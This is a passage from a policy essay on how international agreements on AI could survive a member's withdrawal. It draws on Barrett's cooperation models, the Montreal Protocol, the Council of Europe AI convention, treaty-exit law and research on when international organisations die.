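They also tested the idea on students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. In one version, any single player could link trade to cooperation for the whole group. When trade was worth little, all 20 groups tried this, and fewer than half cooperated. In another version, the link took effect only if four of the five voted for it, and those four then had to cooperate. Three-quarters of the groups tried it and succeeded. Students playing for a few euros are very different from governments, but the result supports waiting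 for enough members before threatening outsiders.

A credible threat can work even against the United States. In 2002 it imposed tariffs on steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, which had decided the previous presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European tariffs were due to begin. Barrett explains that trade rules are easier to enforce than climate rules because trade is between pairs of countries. The EU could therefore hurt the United States without hurting other WTO members.

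### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol used a penalty of this kind to protect the ozone layer. Governments signed it in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, after countries accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

The treaty bans trade between members and non-members in the chemicals and products that contain them. Members had a selfish reason to enforce the ban, because otherwise factories could move to a country outside the treaty and export from there. Barrett thinks this is why outsiders believed the threat of a trade ban. He also writes that members never had to carry it out. From 1990, a Multilateral Fund paid for by rich countries covered poorer countries' costs, which made the threat fairer to them.

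Every country has now joined, and the Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty's members, says they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. A major producer came closest to breaking away in the 1990s, when Russia warned that it would miss its deadlines. According to Barrett, the other members responded with a largely implicit threat to restrict Russia's trade, and the threat worked.

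No large member has ever left the Montreal Protocol, so it is better evidence that penalties prevent departures than that an agreement can survive one. The protocol's 2016 Kigali Amendment provides a little evidence on survival. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and don't harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. Most developed countries must cut their production and use of HFCs by 85% by 2036, and developing countries have until the 2040s to make similar cuts.

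President Barack Obama's administration helped negotiate the amendment, but Trump did not send it to the Senate in his first term. It entered into force on 1 January 2019 without the United States, because it needed only 20 ratifications, from countries of any size. In December 2020, Trump signed a law that required the same 85% cut at home. American chemical companies had lobbied for the law because they made the replacements for HFCs. The Senate approved the amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Supporters could point out that from 2033 members must stop trading HFCs with countries that haven't joined.

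*10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, October 2026) still listed the United States among the countries that had ratified the Kigali Amendment. The country has stayed in while Trump has withdrawn it from dozens of other international bodies. But his administration proposed in 2025 to give American companies more time to stop using HFCs in some equipment, so membership doesn't guarantee unchanged rules at home. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the 198 parties had ratified and that worldwide production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023.

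Money may be the weaker part of the arrangement, because donors have to renew the fund every three years, while a trade ban can stay in force for years without anyone paying for it. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's expert panel estimated the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, only $360 million of it new.

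A sceptic would say that the treaty's design had little to do with this, because CFCs were easy to replace. Barrett's own work supports that view. He wrote in 1998 that the benefits of a ban were so large, and the costs so small, that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The OECD notes that the United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, nine years before the treaty. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the substitutes. In the ten-state example's terms, b was already larger than c for rich countries, so they faced no dilemma. DeSombre, in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls the case "remarkably particular".

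Barrett replies that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. The treaty closed the market for the old chemicals and opened one for the new, so it helped create the cheap substitutes that seem to explain its success. Poorer countries also had much less reason to act alone, and production could have moved to them. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify because of the trade ban.

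Both sides seem partly right. Cheap substitutes probably explain why rich countries wanted to act, and the trade ban and the fund better explain why nearly everyone else followed. For AI, this means penalties matter less for precautions a country would take for its own sake. Washington's restrictions on advanced models in June 2026 look like such a precaution, since Washington acted alone and for its own security. Penalties matter more where a precaution mainly protects foreigners, or where a government thinks the precaution would make its companies lose the lead.

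### When one holdout is enough

In all these examples, each state's restraint does some good whatever the others do. That isn't true of problems with "weakest links", which Barrett illustrates with disease eradication in *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*. If one country fails to stamp out polio, the virus can spread again from there, so the others have to keep vaccinating.

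Suppose each of the ten states gains 20 only if all ten restrain themselves. A state that restrains itself still loses 5. When all ten take part, each has a net gain of 15, while a state that leaves gets 0. No state is tempted to leave, so the agreement needs no penalty. But if domestic politics takes one state out anyway, the other nine each lose 5 and gain nothing by continuing, so they stop. A penalty could force them to continue, but this would only make them worse off.

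States also need a lot of trust in one another to begin. Suppose a state thinks that each of the other nine is equally likely to keep its word, independently of the rest. It should join only if that probability is above about 86%, and the threshold rises with each additional state whose participation is essential.

Which version fits AI depends on the risk. The ten-state example fairly describes fraud or bad medical advice from chatbots. Every developer that tests its models properly prevents some harm, even if a foreign competitor stops testing, so one reversal makes the problem worse without making everyone else's effort pointless.

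An open-weight model that could help someone build a biological weapon is closer to a weakest-link problem. Once one company puts it on the internet, nobody can recall it, and other companies' restraint no longer keeps the capability out of reach. A system that escaped human control would also be a weakest-link problem if it alone could do worldwide harm.

Even then, the remaining states usually have some reason to continue. If the leading developers hold back and a weaker one does not, the dangerous model arrives later, perhaps by the four to nine months that separate the best American and Chinese models. Governments could use that time to repair software or stock up on medicines. The remaining states would have much less reason to continue if the state that left was the leader in AI.

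The examples also assume that a country loses the same amount by restraining itself however many others leave. In AI, competition probably increases that loss when others leave, as Canada and Japan feared it would under Kyoto. Penalties would have to grow as that loss grows. Governments could, for example, restrict AI chips or access to their markets, but the states most able to impose such penalties are also the ones whose reversal would do the most harm.

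For the weakest-link risks, the states that matter are those that could produce the dangerous system, and they are far fewer than the states that might sign a treaty. At present there may be only two, the United States and China. This small number makes an agreement easier to reach and police, since Barrett finds that two states can always sustain cooperation by punishing each other's lapses, provided they expect to keep dealing with each other. But if either government left for reasons of its own, no third state could take its place.

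## Legal rules for joining and leaving

In Barrett's models, a state can leave an agreement as soon as it would benefit from leaving. Real treaties have rules that set the threshold for entry into force, the procedure for leaving, and the notice a departing state must give. These rules can't make an unwilling government cooperate for long, but they affect how quickly a reversal takes effect and whether the treaty still binds everyone else.

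The main example in AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Several countries outside Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped negotiate the convention and may join it.

### What the AI convention requires

The Council of Europe (2024) convention on AI, opened for signature in Vilnius, requires each party to have laws or other measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These must cover transparency, privacy, discrimination and responsibility for harm. People must be able to complain to an authority about AI systems that violate their rights, and must get enough information to contest the systems' decisions. Each party must also give an independent body the power to oversee compliance and report to the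 other parties within two years of joining.

Article 16 is the part of the convention that comes closest to covering safety testing of frontier models. It requires governments to have measures to identify and reduce AI risks, including tests before first use "where appropriate". Governments must also consider whether to ban some uses. But the convention doesn't specify which models need a test or what result counts as a pass, so two governments with very different AI laws could both plausibly claim to comply.

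The convention's exemptions cover much of what worries people about frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is mostly exempt, so the convention barely applies to what a developer does in its own laboratory before release.

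The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. Norway chose to apply them, as did the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures.

A party can change this declaration at any time, so a new government that wanted to free its AI companies from binding rules might not have to leave the convention. It could switch to "other appropriate measures" and announce that voluntary guidelines were enough. Other parties might object that guidelines do not address the risks, but the convention has no court to settle the dispute. The two sides would have to negotiate or agree on another peaceful method.

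### From signature to entry into force

The convention enters into force three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which the Dutch government maintains, showed no other ratification on 23 October. It listed 21 signatories, including the United States. Even if four more had ratified the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

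Some web pages nevertheless treat the convention as in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) said that the convention had passed its threshold and would take effect on 1 November 2025. It listed Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified, but Britain and Norway have only signed, and France has not signed in its own name.

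France probably won't ratify the convention, because the EU has joined on behalf of all its members. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) concluded that only the Union should become a party, since the convention overlaps so heavily with EU law. This makes it harder to reach the threshold of three ratifications from Council of Europe member states. All 27 EU countries are member states, but the EU ratifies once for all of them, and its ratification doesn't count toward the three because the EU itself is not a member state. The three must therefore come from the other 19 member states, 15 of which have signed.

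The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body in which members will discuss how to interpret and amend the convention. If it can't get them, the European Commission is supposed to propose that EU countries join individually. But the parties will settle the voting rules only after the convention has entered into force, so this fallback would come too late to help.

The countries most likely to ratify are moving slowly. Switzerland decided to ratify in February 2025, but it has to change its law first, and a public consultation is planned for spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, OFCOM. In June 2026, Lord Clement-Jones asked in Britain's House of Lords when the government would ratify. The minister replied that the convention was flexible and created no new human rights obligations, but she gave no date, according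 to the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The dates of signature give little reason to blame the American reversal for the delay. Ten of the 21 signatories signed after Trump returned to office, including Canada and Japan, which signed on 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit at which the United States refused to sign the closing statement. Signing requires little of a government, so this is only weak evidence that the reversal did not discourage other countries. But the Swiss delay has an ordinary explanation, and treaties often take years to collect ratifications.

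### What a signature is worth

The American signature creates a small duty. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must not defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". For example, if two countries signed a treaty to return a stolen painting, the one holding the painting could not burn it while its parliament was deciding whether to ratify. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

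It is hard to think of an equivalent for the AI convention. Trump's decision to revoke Biden's reporting rule almost certainly broke no duty, because the United States could still protect human rights against AI later. A signatory does not have to pass the laws that the convention would require of a party.

The duty also ends once a state makes clear that it doesn't intend to join. Clinton had signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, but in May 2002 President George W. Bush's administration wrote to the UN that the United States would not become a party to it. The Dutch database records no such step for the AI convention. But Article 18 doesn't require a formal letter, and Trump's officials have rejected global governance of AI so often that a lawyer could argue the duty has lapsed.

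### Thresholds with and without indispensable states

The AI convention's threshold names no particular country, so the United States can't prevent the convention from taking effect. By contrast, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 enters into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, including the United States, China and India. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force. Kyoto's threshold fell between the two, since it named no country but gave large emitters more weight.

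A treaty with a low threshold can take effect without covering the countries that matter. The AI convention would enter into force if Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay joined the EU in ratifying it. These four countries have fewer than four million people between them and no frontier developer. American companies that sell AI in the EU already have to follow the AI Act, with or without the convention. The convention would therefore pass the test of institutional survival but add almost no constraints on the companies that create most of the risk.

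Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because departures leave it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, unless its text provides otherwise. The AI convention contains no such exception, so if it started with five parties and two left, it would still bind the other three.

### When international law lets a state leave

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Most governments rely on the treaty's own exit clause.

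Article 56 covers treaties that have no exit clause. A state can't leave one of these unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. If there is such a right, the state must give at least 12 months' notice. This rule applied when North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause, in August 1997. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could not do so without the consent of every other party. North Korea is still a party but is widely seen as violating civil and political rights, which shows that a state can be barred from leaving a treaty and still not comply with it.

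Under Article 62, a state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. The state also can't rely on a change that it caused by breaking its own obligations. International judges have read the article narrowly. In a dispute with Slovakia over dams on the Danube, Hungary cited the end of communism, the project's falling profitability and new environmental knowledge, but the International Court of Justice rejected all three arguments in 1997.

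A new government's change of mind would therefore not be enough. Parties to the AI convention would also struggle to rely on rapid progress in AI, even if it made a rule that was easy to follow in 2024 very burdensome by 2027. The convention's preamble mentions "accelerating developments in science and technology", so they could hardly claim that they had not expected such progress.

Under Article 35 of the AI convention, a party can leave at any time, without giving a reason, by notifying the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. In practice, then, no party would need to invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so a notice received on 20 January would end the country's obligations on 1 May. If the AI convention had no exit clause but its nature implied a right to leave,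 Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would require 12 months' notice.

A government that opposed the convention might do more damage by staying than by leaving. Amendments take effect only when every party has accepted them, and the parties must adopt their rules of procedure by consensus. The Council of Europe also needs the parties' unanimous consent before it can invite a country that did not take part in the negotiations to join. One hostile member could stop the convention from becoming stricter and keep out a country such as South Korea or India. An easy exit may therefore be useful to the remaining members.

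### Two exits from arms-control treaties

A state usually has to do more to leave an arms-control treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most countries from having nuclear weapons, lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council three months before leaving. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited US and Soviet missile defences, had a similar clause with six months' notice.

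North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. It blamed joint American and South Korean military exercises and a demand from international inspectors to see two suspected nuclear waste sites. In May the Security Council asked it to reconsider, and American diplomats began talks with it in New York. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. The following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors.

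The freeze ended in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that only one day of its 1993 notice remained. Many lawyers thought it had to give a new three months' notice. The NPT's members have never formally agreed whether it left. The Security Council imposed no penalty at the time, but it imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

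The notice period helped keep North Korea in the treaty in 1993 but had almost no effect in 2003. In 1993 it gave diplomats a three-month deadline to find an offer that North Korea would accept. The offer mattered more than the notice period, which alone would only have delayed the exit. North Korea's stated reasons made little difference either time, because the treaty lets the departing state decide whether its supreme interests are in danger. The other members could dispute the explanation but not overrule it.

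The United States left the ABM Treaty in a more orderly way. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, citing the danger of terrorists or hostile states acquiring long-range missiles. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The United States kept to the treaty until the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and began building missile silos in Alaska two days later. Russia responded on 14 June by declaring that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

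The six-month notice period gave Russia time to prepare, and Bush and Putin signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads in Moscow three weeks before the US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It did not change Bush's mind, and probably nothing would have, because he had campaigned for missile defence. North Korea, by contrast, seems to have been at least partly bargaining, and a notice period is most useful against a government that wants better terms.

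Six months also mattered less in missile defence than it would in AI. The United States could not build a working defence against Russia's missiles in that time, so Russia lost little by waiting. But if a developer started training a more dangerous model the day its government gave notice under the AI convention, the model might well be ready soon after the obligations ended.

### Who may decide to leave

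International law lets a head of state, head of government or foreign minister notify the other parties that their country is leaving a treaty. Domestic law determines whether that person needs permission first, and the rules vary widely between countries.

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty before the president can ratify it, but it has no rule about leaving one. Defenders of presidential power argue that the president runs foreign policy and that presidents have withdrawn from many treaties on their own in recent decades. Critics reply that the Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land and that a president can't repeal a law. In the nineteenth century, presidents usually left treaties with the approval of Congress or the Senate.

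US courts have avoided deciding whether a president can end a treaty without Congress. When President Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the lower courts to dismiss the case without deciding who was right. Four justices considered it a political matter that courts should stay out of, and a fifth thought it premature because Congress as a whole had not confronted the president. A federal judge dismissed a similar case about the ABM Treaty in 2002.

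Congress has since tried to limit the president's power to leave treaties. A 2019 law required the president to warn Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. The first Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department argued that the law was unconstitutional. In 2023 Congress barred any president from withdrawing the United States from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has ruled on whether that law is constitutional.

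On 7 January 2026, Trump used the disputed power on a much larger scale. His memorandum *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) orders withdrawal from 66 bodies, 31 of them linked to the UN. It followed a review he had ordered in February 2025. It cites his authority under the Constitution and the laws in general terms and doesn't mention the Senate.

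For many of the 66, the constitutional dispute hardly arises. The UN Democracy Fund, for instance, is part of the UN, so a country can't resign from it separately. The memorandum therefore defines withdrawal from UN entities as ending participation or funding, as far as the law permits. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is a harder case, because the Senate approved it in 1992. Scholars also disagree about whether a later president could rejoin it based on that vote. If not, rejoining would require the votes of 67 senators, even though one president can withdraw in a year.

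The list includes the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law, but not the AI convention, possibly because the review covered treaties to which the United States is a party, and the United States has only signed this one. Trump could still renounce the signature at any time. Even critics of presidential power would have little reason to object, because the Senate has never voted on the convention. According to the memorandum, Trump's review of further findings "remains ongoing".

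Courts in Britain and South Africa have stopped governments from withdrawing from international agreements without parliament's approval. In January 2017 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed an act of Parliament before they could give notice of leaving the EU. Parliament passed one within two months, so the ruling did not prevent Britain's exit. South Africa's government gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, with effect a year later. On 22 February 2017 a South African court held that the notice was invalid without prior approval from parliament. The government revoked it in March, and South Africa is still a member.

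The one-year notice period was essential to that result. Under the AI convention's exit clause, South Africa's withdrawal would have taken effect by 1 February, three weeks before the judgment. A domestic check on withdrawal is of little use if the treaty lets a government finish leaving before a court or parliament can act.

### The democratic objection

Making a treaty hard to leave seems undemocratic if it prevents a newly elected government from changing AI policy as it promised voters, just because its predecessor signed the treaty. This objection is especially strong for AI, where rules that officials wrote in 2024 may be badly wrong a few years later. It also applies when the new government wants stricter rules but an old treaty promised to keep a market open.

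One reasonable reply is that voters benefit from being able to make promises other countries believe, because a country that can always leave immediately will get less in return for its promises. Another is that people in the other countries may have accepted burdens because of the agreement. But these replies support keeping promises only for a limited time, since few people would think that an election in 2024 should settle a country's AI policy in 2050.

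A right to leave may also encourage countries to join. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, argue that it serves as insurance for states that expect other members to outvote them. Suppose membership of an organisation is worth 10 to a weak state, but the strong members can later pass policies that benefit them at its expense. If the weak state can't leave, they might take 15 from it, which would make it 5 worse off than if it had never joined. If it can leave freely, they can take at most 10, because it would leave if they took more. A weak state that foresees this risk will demand either an exit clause or a veto before it joins.

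To test the idea, Daßler and colleagues examined international organisations founded between 1945 and 2014. Exit clauses were more common in organisations that decide by majority or by weighted votes, which give some states more say than others, than in those where every member has a veto. This fits the theory but is indirect evidence, because the comparison doesn't measure how many states would have stayed out without an exit clause, and organisations that vote by majority may differ from the rest in other ways.

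The insurance argument is also weaker for the AI convention than for many organisations, because no party can impose an amendment on another, so a weak state already has a veto over changes to the text. An exit clause still protects it against other surprises, such as unexpected developments in the technology. However, Daßler and colleagues warn that exit clauses may make departures more likely in the long run, and that they undermine cooperation when an organisation provides a public good, which outsiders can also enjoy. Safety testing is often a public good.

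The democratic objection is a convincing argument for a right to leave, but a much weaker one for letting one person use that right within four months. A vote in the legislature would give a decision to leave more democratic support, and a year's notice would leave time for the vote. The vote should need only a simple majority. If leaving took two-thirds of the US Senate, as joining does, 34 senators could keep the country in a treaty that most voters had turned against.

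Even a year's notice would be a lot to ask in AI, because a year is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China. A government that believed a treaty was making its companies lose that lead would be reluctant to wait, and one that foresaw the problem might refuse to join. Weak states may need a right to leave to protect themselves from strong ones, but the United States would probably want a fast exit so that it could respond if China cheated. A treaty could meet that concern by letting members suspend a rule when another member breaks it, while still requiring a year's notice to leave for any other reason.

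## What happened to international organisations after members left

Governments have used their right to leave fairly often. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), a policy brief for the United Nations University, counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across more than 500 organisations, and finds no recent increase. Exits may seem more common than they are because leaders often threaten to leave, but about 90% of threats did not lead to withdrawal.

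About half of the governments that left an organisation later returned to it. The United States announced in 1983 that it would leave UNESCO, came back in 2003, left again in 2018 and rejoined in 2023. It is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. An organisation that loses a member may therefore only have to last until that country decides to rejoin.

### How often a withdrawal is fatal

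Most international organisations have survived. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three member states, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat. They did not count it as dead if another body replaced or absorbed it, as the World Trade Organization replaced an older trade agreement in 1995. By this definition, 136 organisations died, about a quarter. An organisation's chance of dying in an average year was 0.7%.

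The researchers then used a survival model, a method used in medicine to study how long patients live. It estimates the risk that an organisation which has lasted until a given year will die in that year. It also estimates a coefficient, β, for each type of event, and the event multiplies the risk by e^β. A coefficient of 0 means no change, and one of 0.69 means the risk doubles, in this case from 0.7% to 1.4%. The model also adjusts for an organisation's region, subject and size, and for the two world wars.

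The table converts their coefficients into multipliers. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of multipliers that fit the data.

| Event in the previous year | Coefficient (standard error) | Risk of death multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member announces withdrawal | 0.455 (0.711) | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Each additional member that does so | 0.264 (0.341) | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
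| A founding member announces withdrawal | 1.664 (0.669) | 5.3 | 1.4 to 19.6 |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that an average withdrawal doesn't make an organisation more likely to die. The table supports a weaker claim, because the range of 0.4 to 6.4 includes both no effect and a sixfold increase. The simple counts are more reassuring. Only 7% of the organisations that died had ever had a member withdraw, so withdrawal isn't what usually kills international organisations.

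The evidence on several members leaving at once is even thinner. An earlier draft of the study, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that an organisation's risk of death rose with the share of members that left, but the published version found no clear effect. A result that changes between drafts probably depends on small choices about data and method. Large exits are also rare. In half of the years in which an organisation lost members, it lost less than 4% of its membership.

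A founder's exit is the only type in the table with a clear effect. It raises an organisation's average yearly risk of ending from 0.7% to about 3.7%, so the organisation would still very probably survive the next year. Founders may also leave because an organisation is already failing. The International Tin Council tried to keep the price of tin stable, but new technology reduced demand in the early 1980s. Two founding members, the United States and Brazil, didn't sign its new agreement in 1982, and by 1985 the council could no longer hold up the price. It would probably have failed even if both had stayed. The founder result also stops being statistically significant when the researchers date each exit from when it took effect instead of when the government announced it.

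### When a powerful member leaves

The most relevant result for AI is that organisations were more likely to survive after economically powerful members left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who found this, had expected such exits to be dangerous or make no difference. They count a state as powerful if it is in the top fifth of an organisation's members by GDP or has one of its three largest economies.

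The coefficient is −36.989, with a standard error of 0.288. Taken literally, it means that losing a powerful member cuts an organisation's risk of death to about a ten-quadrillionth of what it was, an effect no real event could have. Almost certainly, no organisation in the data died in the year after a powerful member announced its exit. If so, the model cannot estimate how large the effect is.

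Powerful members left 51 organisations, and five of these (10%) eventually died, compared with about a quarter of all organisations. This comparison overstates how well organisations survive the loss of a powerful member, because those that died young had less chance to be among the 51.

An organisation might still plausibly recover from such a loss, by reforming or because the member returns. The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which helps poorer countries build up industry. UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget, so it cut staff and reorganised. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. In other cases the powerful member came back. The researchers found that organisations were less likely to die after withdrawals that ended in a return, but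 this is partly circular, because a state can only rejoin an organisation that still exists.

By their count, the United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, rejoined six, and none of the 12 died. (This count seems to omit the Tin Council, which they discuss elsewhere.)

The International Bauxite Association, one of the five organisations that died, is a closer parallel to AI than UNIDO is. Countries that mine bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, founded it in 1974. Australia, which produced 30% of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave. The association was already losing other members and running short of money, and it dissolved later that decade. A group of producers has little power over a market if the largest producer is not a member. The United States has a much larger share of AI than Australia had of bauxite. Epoch AI estimates that it has 72%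 of the computing power added since 2022.

### Large staffs and long lives

An organisation's staff may matter more than which members leave. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) applied a similar survival model to a sample of 150 organisations founded since 1815, of which 36 had died by 2014. In its main model for the period after 1945, organisations with more than 50 staff had a risk of death about 89% lower than smaller ones (95% range roughly 41% to 98%). A large staff can look for compromises between members, find new tasks when the old ones run out and persuade other donors to replace lost funding.

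Debre and Dijkstra found that treaty flexibility made no detectable difference to whether an organisation survived, though they had also expected it to help. Their measure of flexibility combined whether the founding treaty allowed withdrawal, could be amended and left room for interpretation, and whether members could decide by majority. An exit clause may help persuade a country to join, as the insurance argument holds, but there is little sign that it helps the organisation last longer.

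The staff result probably overstates the benefit of a large staff. Governments give large staffs to organisations they value, and would be slower to abandon those anyway. Exact staff numbers were also missing for a third of the sample, mostly for organisations that had failed. The researchers classed an organisation as small if they found descriptions of it but no sign of a sizeable staff, so some dead organisations may count as small only because they left few records. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022), a later study, used a broader definition of a major organisation, based on membership, powers or staff. It found that 10% of major organisations had died, compared with 33% of minor ones.

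Only four organisations with large staffs died in the 2020 sample. Huge political shocks ended three of them: the League of Nations, the Soviet bloc's economic council and the commission that oversaw the occupation of the Rhineland after the First World War. The fourth was the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which dealt with computing policy. According to Debre and Dijkstra, it died because of rapid change in its field and competition from UNESCO. It is also one of the five organisations that died after losing a powerful member. One case proves little, but AI is changing faster than computing did then, and its international bodies overlap more.

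### Whether others follow

An organisation that survives one member's exit may still be in trouble if other members follow. The 2026 brief says this is uncommon, and that most withdrawals involve one country with a complaint about one organisation. Clusters of exits often occur because a single country leaves several bodies at once, as Canada did to save money in the early 2010s. However, the same two researchers reported in 2019 that contagion was one of the main factors behind withdrawals.

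These findings address different questions. The 2019 work examined what makes a state more likely to leave, and found that the exit of a powerful member does. The brief describes what usually happens after an exit, and most exits involve less powerful members. A very small risk can also increase greatly and still be small. Suppose an organisation has 100 members, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving in a given year. A powerful member then leaves, which triples that chance for each of the other 99. The probability that at least one of them leaves that year rises from about 9% to 26%, so there is still about a three in four chance that nobody follows.

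Sometimes several members leave in succession. Britain, which had stayed in UNIDO in the 1990s, left in 2012, and eight more countries left by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call this a "virtual domino effect", but add that countries may leave around the same time because they share a complaint. In 1982, for example, the International Whaling Commission agreed to suspend commercial whaling, and several countries that wanted to keep hunting whales left or threatened to. They were reacting to the same decision, so they would not have needed to copy each other. Governments that worry about falling behind in AI might likewise loosen their rules without the United States doing so first.

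The best evidence on whether other members imitate a country that leaves comes from Brexit. *Brexit domino?* (Walter, 2020) used six surveys of 58,959 people in the other 27 EU countries, taken between July 2017 and December 2019. About a quarter said they would vote to leave the EU. People who thought Brexit would go well for Britain were more likely to want their own country to leave, even after adjusting for their general opinion of the EU. This correlation alone is weak evidence of imitation, because people who already want to leave have a reason to believe that leaving works.

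The timing is more convincing. In spring 2019 it became clear that Britain would not be ready to leave on 29 March as planned, and the EU extended the deadline twice in two chaotic weeks. Support for leaving fell in the other EU countries, then partly recovered once Boris Johnson had secured a deal. Walter also surveyed 2,241 Swiss voters around the missed deadline and found that they became more willing to cooperate with the EU after it. She concludes that Brexit both encouraged and deterred others, but that deterrence was stronger during the negotiations. Politicians seem to have reacted similarly. An analysis published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2023) found that nationalist parties on the continent called for exits when Brexit seemed to be going well and turned to reforming the EU when it did not.

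The deterrent effect of Brexit may fade. The University of Surrey's *From deterrent to contagion* argues that Brexit made leaving the EU a practical possibility, which politicians could exploit once people forget the chaos of Britain's exit.

Deterring other members from leaving also depends on the departing country visibly suffering. Walter points out that the remaining members face a dilemma, because generous terms preserve trade but encourage others to leave. The EU chose to take a hard line with Britain, and was able to because Britain needed access to its market. A government that left an AI agreement might lose little more than a seat at some meetings, while its companies saved the cost of compliance. If those companies then did well, other countries would see that leaving had worked.

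Arias argues in *When Trump Withdraws from Global Agreements Will the Public Follow* that a withdrawal announcement mainly influences the leader's own supporters, and that public support for the agreement in other countries largely holds when the United States leaves. But AI policy rarely decides elections, so ministers who want to follow the United States may not have to persuade the public first.

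### What the leaver pays

A state that leaves a treaty seems to get slightly less cooperation from other states afterwards. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt examined 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the UN from 1945 to 2010 and identified 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty while others stayed. He compared treaty members with similar non-members, before and after each exit, by counting how many other treaties they joined to which the leaver already belonged.

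Over the seven years after an exit, the leaver's former partners joined 7.9% fewer such treaties than they would have if they had followed the same trend as the outsiders. The outsiders hardly reacted. If the leaver had simply gained a reputation for breaking promises, the outsiders should have become wary too. Schmidt therefore thinks the damage comes from the leaver's broken relationship with its former partners. The drop began only after the exit, so a gradual drift apart does not easily explain it.

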